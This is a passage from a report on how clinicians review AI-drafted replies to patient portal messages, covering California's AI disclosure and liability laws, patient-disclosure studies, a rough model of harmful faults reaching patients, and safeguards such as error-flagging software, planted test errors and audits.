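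Overworked clinicians also make mistakes without AI. To show that pressure makes them rely more on drafts, an experiment would have to vary both the workload and the presence of a draft. The following miss rates are invented, and show two ways such an experiment could turn out for the same dangerous symptom:

| | Light workload | Heavy workload | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
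| No draft | 20% | 35% | 15 |
| Faulty draft, first possible result | 40% | 55% | 15 |
| Faulty draft, second possible result | 40% | 75% | 35 |

In the first result, clinicians miss more when their workload is heavy, but the draft does the same amount of harm whether the workload is heavy or light. In the second, a heavy workload doubles the harm from a faulty draft, from 20 percentage points to 40, and a health system would have good reason to worry about clinicians who use drafts mainly to get through a backlog.

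## California's disclosure law and the legal weight of clinician review

Since January 1, 2025, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), or AB 3030, has generally required clinics in the state to label AI-written messages to patients as AI-generated. A message is exempt if a licensed person has reviewed it.

### Which messages need a notice

AB 3030 applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about "patient clinical information", meaning information about a patient's health status. It doesn't apply to messages about scheduling, billing or other clerical matters.

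A message covered by the law must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for contacting a human at the clinic. The law specifies where the disclaimer goes but not its exact wording. In a letter, email or other occasional message, it must appear prominently at the beginning. In an online chat or a video, it must stay visible throughout, and in an audio message, the patient must hear it at the start and the end.

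Neither requirement applies if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the message. Physicians and registered nurses qualify. Medical assistants, who were among the reviewers in Colorado, probably don't, because California doesn't license them. A clinic that lets medical assistants send AI drafts about patients' health without review by a qualifying provider would then need to label those replies.

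The exemption for reviewed messages was added later. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an early draft of the bill required a disclaimer on these messages too, although the disclaimer could mention that a human provider had reviewed the message.

AB 3030 does not list specific penalties, as the law firm Duane Morris (2024) noted. The state enforces it through its existing powers over licensed facilities and clinics, and the medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians. Violations could be hard to detect, because a patient can't tell whether an unlabeled message was reviewed or should have carried a label. An investigator would probably need the clinic's records of who opened the draft and for how long.

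### The same reply sent in three ways

Consider again the invented draft for the patient on apixaban, which approves ibuprofen, repeats an outdated dose and ignores her black stools.

| How the clinic sends the reply | Does AB 3030 require a notice? | What the patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| The software sends it automatically | Yes | All three faults, below a notice |
| A physician reads it, checks the chart and carefully edits it | No | A corrected reply, without a notice |
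| A physician glances at it and sends it unchanged | Only if the glance doesn't count as reading and reviewing | All three faults, possibly without a notice |

A notice would not necessarily make the automatic reply lawful. Only a licensed human may practice medicine in California, and AI may not diagnose or treat patients, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Telling a particular patient which drugs she can combine looks a lot like treatment. A physician's signature on the automatic reply could also be a problem, because AB 489, a 2025 bill sponsored by the California Medical Association, prohibits AI systems from misleading patients into thinking they are interacting with a licensed professional.

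The carefully edited reply is clearly exempt under AB 3030 because the provider read and reviewed it. The exemption doesn't require the provider to change the message.

AB 3030 leaves unclear whether its exemption covers a reply sent after a glance. The law does not define "read" or "reviewed", set a minimum time, or require the provider to open the chart or record what they checked. Using both words suggests that a provider has to do more than read, but the text doesn't specify what. A physician who sends a 100-word draft after three seconds can't have read it all, so a medical board could reasonably decide that the exemption does not apply. A physician who spends 25 seconds reading every word has a much better claim to the exemption, even without opening the chart.

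The exemption also concerns only the AI-generated message, not the patient's own, so a physician who reads the draft carefully but skims what the patient wrote may qualify and still miss a mention of black stools. AB 3030 is a disclosure law and, as LexBlog points out, does not directly regulate the content of clinical messages, so qualifying for its exemption doesn't show that a reply is safe.

### The 2026 law on professional judgment

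AB 1979, a newer California law, comes closer to regulating the review itself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it should take effect in January 2027, since most California laws take effect the January after they are signed. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), lists AB 3030's notice rule as existing law and leaves it in place.

AB 1979 adds two main duties for clinics that use AI in patient care. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when a clinical decision support system informs care. They must also not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

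The first duty probably covers only some AI drafts. The law defines a clinical decision support system as AI whose recommendations or other output aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A draft that advises a patient with a swollen leg to come in next week seems to fit. A draft that explains how to prepare for a blood test probably doesn't, because the definition excludes patient education that requires no professional license. Reminders and other communication that involves no professional judgment are exempt from both duties.

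Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, said that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". She cited a 2023 study in which a systematically biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%.

The legislature nevertheless weakened the bill's review requirement. The April 2026 version, which the Medical Board of California analyzed in May, would have required clinics to ensure that a professional *exercises* independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on AI output. That version counted educating patients about their health problems as a clinical decision. The final law requires only that the professional keep the ability to exercise judgment. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) likewise describes the law as ensuring that providers "can use their own professional judgment".

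A physician who is free to rewrite every draft has that ability even if they send them all unread. AB 1979 may therefore do little about careless review, but it could help where the clinic makes careful review impossible. For example, a clinic that expected a physician to review 60 drafted replies in 20 minutes might struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

### Who answers for a missed error

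A patient who has a serious bleed after a physician sends the apixaban reply unchanged might sue the physician, the health system and the company that supplied the AI. AB 3030's exemption applies only to the notice requirement, so it doesn't settle any of these claims.

A physician who uses AI must still meet the standard of care, which the Medical Board of California describes as the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful and prudent physicians ordinarily use in similar circumstances. Missing an error isn't automatically negligent. Approving ibuprofen for someone on a blood thinner would be hard to defend, but missing the outdated dose might be easier to excuse if the cardiologist's telephone note was hard to find.

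A physician might also argue that most colleagues would have missed the same error, as most did for each planted error in the MedStar simulation. This defense would be incomplete, because the standard is what a careful physician would do, and a common practice may still be careless. Courts would have to decide how thoroughly a careful physician checks an AI draft and whether a full inbox excuses a quicker check.

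A health system is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It could also be negligent itself, for example if it gave the model outdated chart data, set it to leave out warnings without making sure staff phoned the patients who needed them, or left clinicians too little time for review.

The vendor's position is less clear. AB 316, published by Public.Law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This probably matters little for a reviewed draft, because a human sent it. The vendor would more naturally argue that the physician should have caught the error, and AB 316 still allows defenses based on causation.

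That argument can take two forms. Under *comparative fault*, the court divides responsibility among the parties. Under *superseding cause*, a later event, here the physician's failure to correct the draft, relieves the vendor of all liability. If a jury put the loss at $500,000 and gave the vendor 20% of the fault, the vendor's share would be $100,000, but the vendor would owe nothing if the physician's mistake were a superseding cause.

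Superseding cause is usually the harder argument to win, because the later event generally has to be highly unusual or hard to foresee. A company that relies on clinicians to correct its drafts should expect them to miss some errors, and studies that find high miss rates make it harder for the company to claim otherwise.

AB 2575, a bill the legislature passed in August 2026, would have barred companies and health systems that developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision support system from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026). They could still have argued comparative fault. The ban would not have applied to malpractice suits against the clinicians who provided the care.

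The union National Nurses United supported the bill because developers and health systems can try to shift responsibility to the human in the loop. In a letter from the California Hospital Association, a coalition that included hospitals and physicians objected that clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility" and that the bill would let workers override AI output without supervision. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since clinicians can be formally responsible for every message even if the vendor or the health system has made errors likely.

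Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. In Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Azra Bihorac notes that Newsom objected in his veto message to having the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards in retaliation cases, but did not discuss the liability clause. The veto therefore doesn't show that he thought vendors should be able to use a clinician's failure to correct an AI draft as a defense. It leaves courts to decide whether that failure can cut off a vendor's liability.

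### Whether to tell patients about reviewed drafts

AB 3030 allows clinics to label reviewed messages but does not require it. The main argument for labeling them is that patients will otherwise think a clinician wrote the reply, and they may mind if AI drafted it.

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence-Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a Duke University experiment that tested how patients react to disclosure. Members of Duke's patient advisory committee preferred lightly edited AI replies to physicians' own. Of 2,511 people surveyed, 1,455 responded (HealthDay, 2025). The researchers invented three patient messages of low, medium and high seriousness, and GPT-3.5 drafted the AI replies. They also varied what they told respondents about who had written the reply.

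Respondents slightly preferred the AI-drafted text but were slightly less satisfied when they learned that AI was involved. More than 75% were satisfied either way. HealthExec's *To tell or not to tell* says that disclosure reversed the preference for AI text, but in their systematic review, Hu and colleagues report that respondents preferred the AI replies regardless of disclosure. The preference for the AI's text is easy to confuse with the effect of labeling the reply as AI-drafted.

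Respondents gave similar ratings whether they were told that a human had written the reply or were told nothing. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people may assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, many patients who receive an unlabeled AI draft wrongly believe a human wrote it, and correcting that belief lowers satisfaction only slightly. But the respondents were judging replies to invented messages, and members of an advisory committee may not be typical patients.

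The Duke survey experiment also measured satisfaction rather than a label's effect on safety. A label might help patients catch errors that their clinicians missed. The patient on apixaban knows that her cardiologist lowered her dose and that she mentioned black stools. If she learned that AI had drafted the reply, she might be quicker to question it. However, a label might also make a patient doubt a correct instruction to go to the emergency department.

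Physicians who have used the drafts disagree about disclosure. *When AI Writes Back* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 physicians at the University of California, Irvine, who had used Epic's tool for at least three months. Most saw no ethical problem as long as a physician reviewed each reply. One compared this review to signing off on a reply from a nurse or a resident, which would suggest that an AI draft needs no special label.

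The comparison works only if the review is thorough. The same physician said that sending a message without vetting it would be "a huge ethical problem". Another worried that overworked medical assistants might "just point and click". The interviews recorded physicians' opinions of review but did not test how well they reviewed messages.

Some of the physicians considered a disclaimer sufficient, while others thought patients should consent to the use of AI. A psychiatrist feared that patients would take the disclaimer to mean nobody had checked the reply, and would then doubt everything in it. The psychiatrist avoided AI drafts or removed the disclaimer for patients with "technology paranoia". Another physician expected patients to resent paying for a reply that AI had drafted, even though a physician had spent time verifying it.

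Exempting reviewed messages can also be defended on practical grounds, because the current rule gives a clinic that wants to avoid the label a reason to have a clinician read the draft. If every AI-assisted message needed the same label, that incentive would disappear, although clinics would still have reason to review drafts to avoid harming patients and being sued.

A label that mentions both the AI and the reviewer would meet most of the physicians' objections. The early draft of AB 3030 allowed this, and Colorado's label named the staff member who had edited the message. Such a label could be brief, and the Duke respondents preferred the shortest disclosure they saw. "Drafted with AI and reviewed by Dr. Lee" would tell patients that a person was involved, but many would probably take "reviewed" to mean that Dr. Lee had checked their chart, which AB 3030 does not require.

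## How much risk sign-off removes and what can be added to it

The results from the simulations and the live clinics can go into one rough calculation of how many harmful faults reach patients through AI drafts:

Harmful faults sent = messages × use rate × share of used drafts with a harmful fault × miss rate

Suppose clinicians reply to 1,000 messages, each with an AI draft available. At the Stanford pilot's use rate of 20%, they would start 200 replies from a draft. If 7% of drafts had a harmful fault, as in the Boston oncologists' assessments, 14 of those 200 would have one. If clinicians missed two thirds of these faults, as in the MedStar simulation, about nine would reach patients, compared with all 14 if they sent the drafts without review.

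These figures are only an illustration, because they come from different clinicians, patients and settings, and from older models. The 7% counts drafts that *could* cause severe harm, and the oncologists mostly thought harm unlikely, so nine faulty replies would not necessarily injure nine patients.

On these numbers, review removes a third of the harmful faults in the drafts that clinicians use. Clinicians avoid far more harmful faults by discarding drafts. If software sent every draft automatically, 70 of the 1,000 replies would have a harmful fault. Clinicians discard 800 of the drafts, including 56 of those 70, and write their own replies instead. The formula leaves out any faults in the replies they write.

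### Which input matters most

Halving any one of the three rates halves the result, so in principle they matter equally, though some are much less certain than others.

| Input | Starting value | Low value | Faults sent | High value | Faults sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use rate | 20% | 8% | 3.7 | 58% | 27.1 |
| Share of used drafts with a harmful fault | 7% | 1% | 1.3 | 12% | 16.0 |
| Miss rate | 67% | 18% | 2.5 | 75% | 10.5 |

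The three starting values together give 9.3 faults, and each row changes one of them. The low use rate comes from Chen and colleagues' Stanford sample from the winter of 2024–25, in which 132 of 1,570 drafts were used. The high use rate comes from Groningen. The 12% is the largest possible share of the Boston drafts that raised a concern about severe harm or death, and the 1% is a guess at what a current model might achieve. Doctors in the children's emergency department missed 18% of unsupported statements, and the MedStar physicians missed the possible ketoacidosis 75% of the time.

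The share of drafts with a harmful fault has the widest range and the weakest evidence, and it depends heavily on how researchers count faults. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two AI models check thousands of possible errors in notes from three AI scribes. Changing only the review instruction given to the same model raised the share of possible errors confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A health system that uses a published fault rate therefore needs to know what the reviewers were told to count.

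Increasing the miss rate can do less additional harm, because the rate is already high. Reviewers who caught nothing would send 14 faults instead of nine. With all three inputs at their low values, patients would receive about one harmful fault per 7,000 replies. At their high values, patients would receive 52 per 1,000. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing changes to the process than for predicting harm at a particular clinic.

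### Where the formula is too simple

The formula applies a fault rate measured across all drafts to the drafts clinicians use, but clinicians may choose the better ones. In the Stanford audit, the checker counted 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.65 per draft overall. If harmful faults were less common in used drafts by the same proportion, about four would reach patients instead of nine.

The true benefit is probably smaller, because the faults that lead clinicians to discard a draft are often the ones they would have corrected anyway. Suppose seven of the 14 harmful faults are easy to see and reviewers miss 20% of them, while the other seven are hard to see and reviewers miss 90%. Patients then receive 7.7 faults on average. If clinicians discard four of the drafts with easy faults and start from sound drafts instead, there are 29% fewer faulty drafts, but patients still receive 6.9 faults,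 only 10% fewer. The miss rate also rises from 55% to 69% with equally careful review, because a larger share of the remaining faults is hard to see.

A discarded draft might also do harm, if reading it leads the clinician to make the same mistake in their own reply. In the starting example, clinicians discard 56 drafts with a harmful fault. If this happened with 10% of them, another five or six faulty replies would go out, and the formula does not include these. How often this happens in portal messaging is unknown.

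A better model changes both how often drafts contain faults and how often reviewers miss them. Suppose a new model halves the share of drafts with a harmful fault to 3.5%, and reviewers, who now rarely find anything wrong, miss 80% of faults instead of 67%. Patients would then receive 5.6 faults, down from 9.3. The reviewers' reduced vigilance offsets only part of the model's benefit.

A clinic with careful reviewers has more to lose if a better model makes them relax. If they miss 20% of faults with the old model, the clinic sends 2.8 faults to patients. If they miss 50% with the new model, it sends 3.5, so its patients are worse off even though the new model is better.

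Higher use could have the same effect, as in the earlier example where use rose from 20% to 60%. But the additional drafts replace replies that clinicians would have written themselves, so patients are worse off only if those replies would have been safer.

### The comparison with clinicians writing alone

The best argument for keeping the drafts despite the miss rate is that clinicians also make mistakes without AI. A reviewer who misses two thirds of faulty drafts may still send safer replies than they would write from scratch.

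In the starting example, 7% of the drafts that clinicians start from have a harmful fault and reviewers catch a third of these, so 4.7% of the replies still have one when they go out. The drafts make those replies safer if the same clinicians, writing alone, would have put a harmful fault in more than 4.7% of them. At that catch rate, review offsets the model's extra faults as long as the model produces no more than one and a half times as many harmful faults as the clinicians would. This assumes that reviewers add no new faults while editing.

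Experts make a fair number of errors when they answer questions alone. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues, 2025) used 50 questions that had come up in the daily work of radiation oncologists. Three senior specialists with access to the medical literature each answered all 50, as did an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The physician who had asked each question then rated the answers without knowing who wrote them. These physicians judged 19 of the specialists' 150 answers (13%) potentially harmful, compared with 8 of the model's 50 (16%).

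If reviewers missed two thirds of the model's harmful answers, about 11% of all answers would still be harmful, slightly below the specialists' own rate. Fifty questions are far too few to establish such a small difference, and they came from colleagues rather than patients. The 13% also can't be compared with Boston's 4.7%, because "potentially harmful" is a much looser standard than severe harm.

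In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, raters classed 17% of experts' answers about weight-loss surgery as incorrect and 10% as potentially harmful or misleading, compared with about 5% and 3% of chatbots' answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, however, physicians outperformed ChatGPT on questions about medicines, and investigators found clinically relevant errors in both sets of answers.

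Patients' concerns can apparently go unanswered even when AI doesn't draft the replies. *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication*, which predates AI drafts, describes 70 message threads, 11 of which apparently left an issue unresolved. The number of real failures may be lower, because the researchers couldn't tell whether somebody had later phoned the patient.

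Clinicians seem much more reliable when a message describes an obvious emergency. *Insecure messaging* (Lee, Matthias and colleagues, 2020) asked 20 primary care clinicians to reply to five invented messages. Nearly all of them told a patient who had chest pain while away from home to go to an emergency department. At MedStar, by contrast, only five of 20 physicians dealt properly with the child's possible ketoacidosis.

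The contrast is suggestive, but the drafts may not explain it. Chest pain is a well-known warning sign, whereas a vomiting child usually has something minor. The clinicians in 2020 also had a light load. Nine received ten or fewer messages a week, and none found the volume unmanageable.

The most direct comparison is still the cataract experiment by Sharma and colleagues, where edited drafts received half as many harmful ratings as answers written from scratch, a statistically significant difference. But those questions were mostly routine, so we can't assume the same benefit for a message about a swollen leg.

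A clinic's overall error count could hide this difference. If drafts prevented ten incomplete answers about diet but caused two missed emergencies, the count would fall by eight while patients became less safe. A fair comparison has to separate routine questions from new symptoms and weight errors by how badly they could hurt someone.

### What each added safeguard could change

To reduce risk, a safeguard has to lower at least one of the formula's inputs. Most of the safeguards below are proposals or in limited use, and software that flags errors is the only one for which this report includes a direct test on reviewers.

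| Safeguard | Input it could lower | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only for suitable messages | Use rate, and the share of drafts with a harmful fault | Some clinics do this in a limited form |
| Highlighting drug names and doses | Miss rate, for false statements | Proposed |
| Software that flags likely errors | Miss rate, or the share of faulty drafts if it blocks them | Small test on clinicians reviewing medical summaries |
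| Planted test errors with feedback | Miss rate | Proposed |
| Audits of sent replies | Miss rate, if clinicians learn from the results | Proposed |
| Training | Miss rate | In use, with an unknown effect |

**Drafting replies only to suitable messages** could be the most effective change if harmful faults are concentrated in a few kinds of message. Suppose messages about new symptoms make up 10% of the drafts that clinicians use but half of the harmful faults. If the clinic stops drafting replies to them, clinicians lose a tenth of the drafts they use, but the number of faulty drafts in use falls from 14 to 7 and the number of faults sent falls from 9.3 to 4.7.

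The software first has to recognise those messages. If it misses a fifth of them, about 5.6 faults still reach patients. The woman on apixaban asked about ibuprofen and mentioned her black stools at the end, so a classifier that relied on her main question would probably let the draft through. Clinicians also have to answer the excluded messages without a draft, and will make some mistakes.

This rule would fit how clinicians already prefer to work. In the 2020 experiment, they agreed that urgent problems and messages raising several issues were unsuitable for a written reply. MedStar Health's *Making AI-Powered Healthcare Communication Safer for You and Your Family* describes a standard under which AI tools that communicate with patients should not handle complex clinical questions and should pass emergencies to a nurse or doctor. It also warns that relying on a double-check alone "isn't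 a true safety net".

Biro and Ratwani suggest that developers highlight critical parts of a draft, such as medication names, to remind doctors to verify them. Highlighting might have helped with the misspelt drug in their simulation and could prompt a reviewer to check an outdated dose, but it can't draw attention to a diagnosis that the draft doesn't mention.

Suppose half of the 9.3 faults that reach patients are false statements about drugs and half are omissions. If highlighting let reviewers catch half of those false statements, about seven faults would still reach patients. The real gain could well be smaller, because most of the harmful drafts in the Boston study were wrong about urgency.

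**Software that flags likely errors** can be added to sign-off. One example is the Stanford checker, which its developers compared with a physician's labels, but they did not test whether clinicians review better with it. *CARE* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which three clinicians reviewed medical summaries, each randomly assigned to appear with or without flags for omissions and invented content. With flags, all three covered more of the true omissions and also highlighted more of them themselves.

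Part of that gain is automatic, because the researchers counted an omission as covered if either the clinician or the software had pointed it out. The flags alone covered 56.7% of omissions, and the clinicians independently highlighted only about half of the omissions that the software flagged. A flag doesn't help the patient if the clinician sees it and dismisses it.

Omissions are also hard for software to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested whether AI checkers would score clinical notes lower after researchers removed facts from some and added or altered facts in others. Eight versions of an ordinary checker scored the damaged note below the intact one for 79% to 94% of the notes with added or altered facts, but for only 50% to 63% of those with omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

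The checkers did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. For a portal message, this method would list facts such as "black stools for two days" and check whether the reply addressed each one.

Suppose a checker did equally well on AI drafts. Among 200 used drafts, it would flag about five of the 14 with a harmful fault and 12 of the 186 without one. If clinicians corrected all five and still missed two thirds of the other harmful faults, about six would reach patients, compared with nine without the checker. If clinicians assumed unflagged drafts were safe and missed every harmful fault in them, nearly nine would still reach patients.

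False alarms could also be a problem, because a busy clinician may stop reading a list in which many items seem wrong. The software in *OmitEHR* (2026) ranks possible omissions in AI-written hospital summaries. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.8. That was better than an ordinary AI checker, but the test did not measure how the suggestions affected review.

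A clinic could occasionally plant an error in a draft and tell the reviewer straight away whether they caught it. Airport security software similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

If a physician starts 50 replies a week from drafts and one draft in 200 has a serious fault, planting one more fault a week would make faults five times as common, giving the physician more reason to stay alert. A clinic with 50 such physicians would also have about 200 planted faults a month, enough to estimate its miss rate to within six or seven percentage points.

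Writing convincing errors by hand takes time, but software could help. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes a method for inserting errors into medical answers to test AI systems. A second model accepts an altered answer only if it has exactly one error, the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and the wording doesn't reveal it. A clinic would still need a physician to check the inserted errors and software to stop the test replies from reaching patients.

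A random audit prevents little harm directly. If a second clinician checked a tenth of the AI-assisted replies on the day they went out, and caught a third of the remaining faults, the clinic could phone about one affected patient for every 3,000 messages. A second check of every AI-assisted reply before it went out would prevent about three faults per 1,000 messages, but would double the work of review.

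Audits are useful mainly because they can show clinicians what they miss. Sharma and colleagues propose countering overreliance with periodic audits and by asking doctors to justify their edits. AI could help pick replies for a person to examine. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that an AI judge's assessments of answers to questions about surgery closely matched physicians'. The paper warns that such a judge may be less reliable on safety and may share the errors of the system it is checking. Clinics would also have to keep the audit instructions the same from month to month, because Fox and colleagues' results show how much a change in wording can affect the count.

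Biro and Ratwani want training materials to warn clinicians about missed errors, and Emory already requires a course and a quiz. But in the Pakistan trial, bad AI advice still influenced physicians who had taken a course, and the trial could not show whether the course had helped.

General medical experience seems to offer some protection, though not consistently. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviewed, moderately experienced readers were only 24.8% accurate when the AI was wrong, barely better than inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that training level protected much more, but the researchers say this result needs to be confirmed in larger groups. In both studies the protection came from years of clinical work, which a short course on AI can't replace.

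### Testing review before deployment

A health system can test its drafts and its reviewers before any patient is involved. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Johns Hopkins for testing AI on real portal messages, separate from the live health record. It holds 6,941 requests for medical advice from 497 patient accounts, mostly relevant to dementia. Staff can use the AI to sort messages, flag urgent ones and draft replies, and can compare a conversation with and without the AI's suggestions.

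Running all the tasks takes about five seconds per message and costs at most about four cents. Gleason and colleagues tested whether the system worked, but did not measure how accurate the drafts or the reviewers were. They noticed that some drafts were long and generic and failed to address the patient's concern.

The system would need changes before it could give a realistic miss rate. Clinicians who tried it wanted more information about each patient, without which a reviewer can't spot an outdated dose. The software that hides patients' identities also sometimes masks the names of medicines, so a reviewer might not be able to see that a draft names the wrong one. Invented patients would avoid the privacy problem, and language models can now create realistic cases cheaply, according to the radiology simulation study.

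With a suitable set of cases, a health system could randomly assign clinicians to write replies without a draft, review drafts, or review drafts with an added safeguard such as flags. All the clinicians would answer the same messages, with the chart available. Each of the two groups with drafts would need roughly 140 reviews of faulty drafts to give the test a good chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from two thirds to one half. If each clinician sees four faulty drafts, that is about 35 clinicians per group. The test would need somewhat more than that because a clinician who misses one fault is probably more likely to miss the next.
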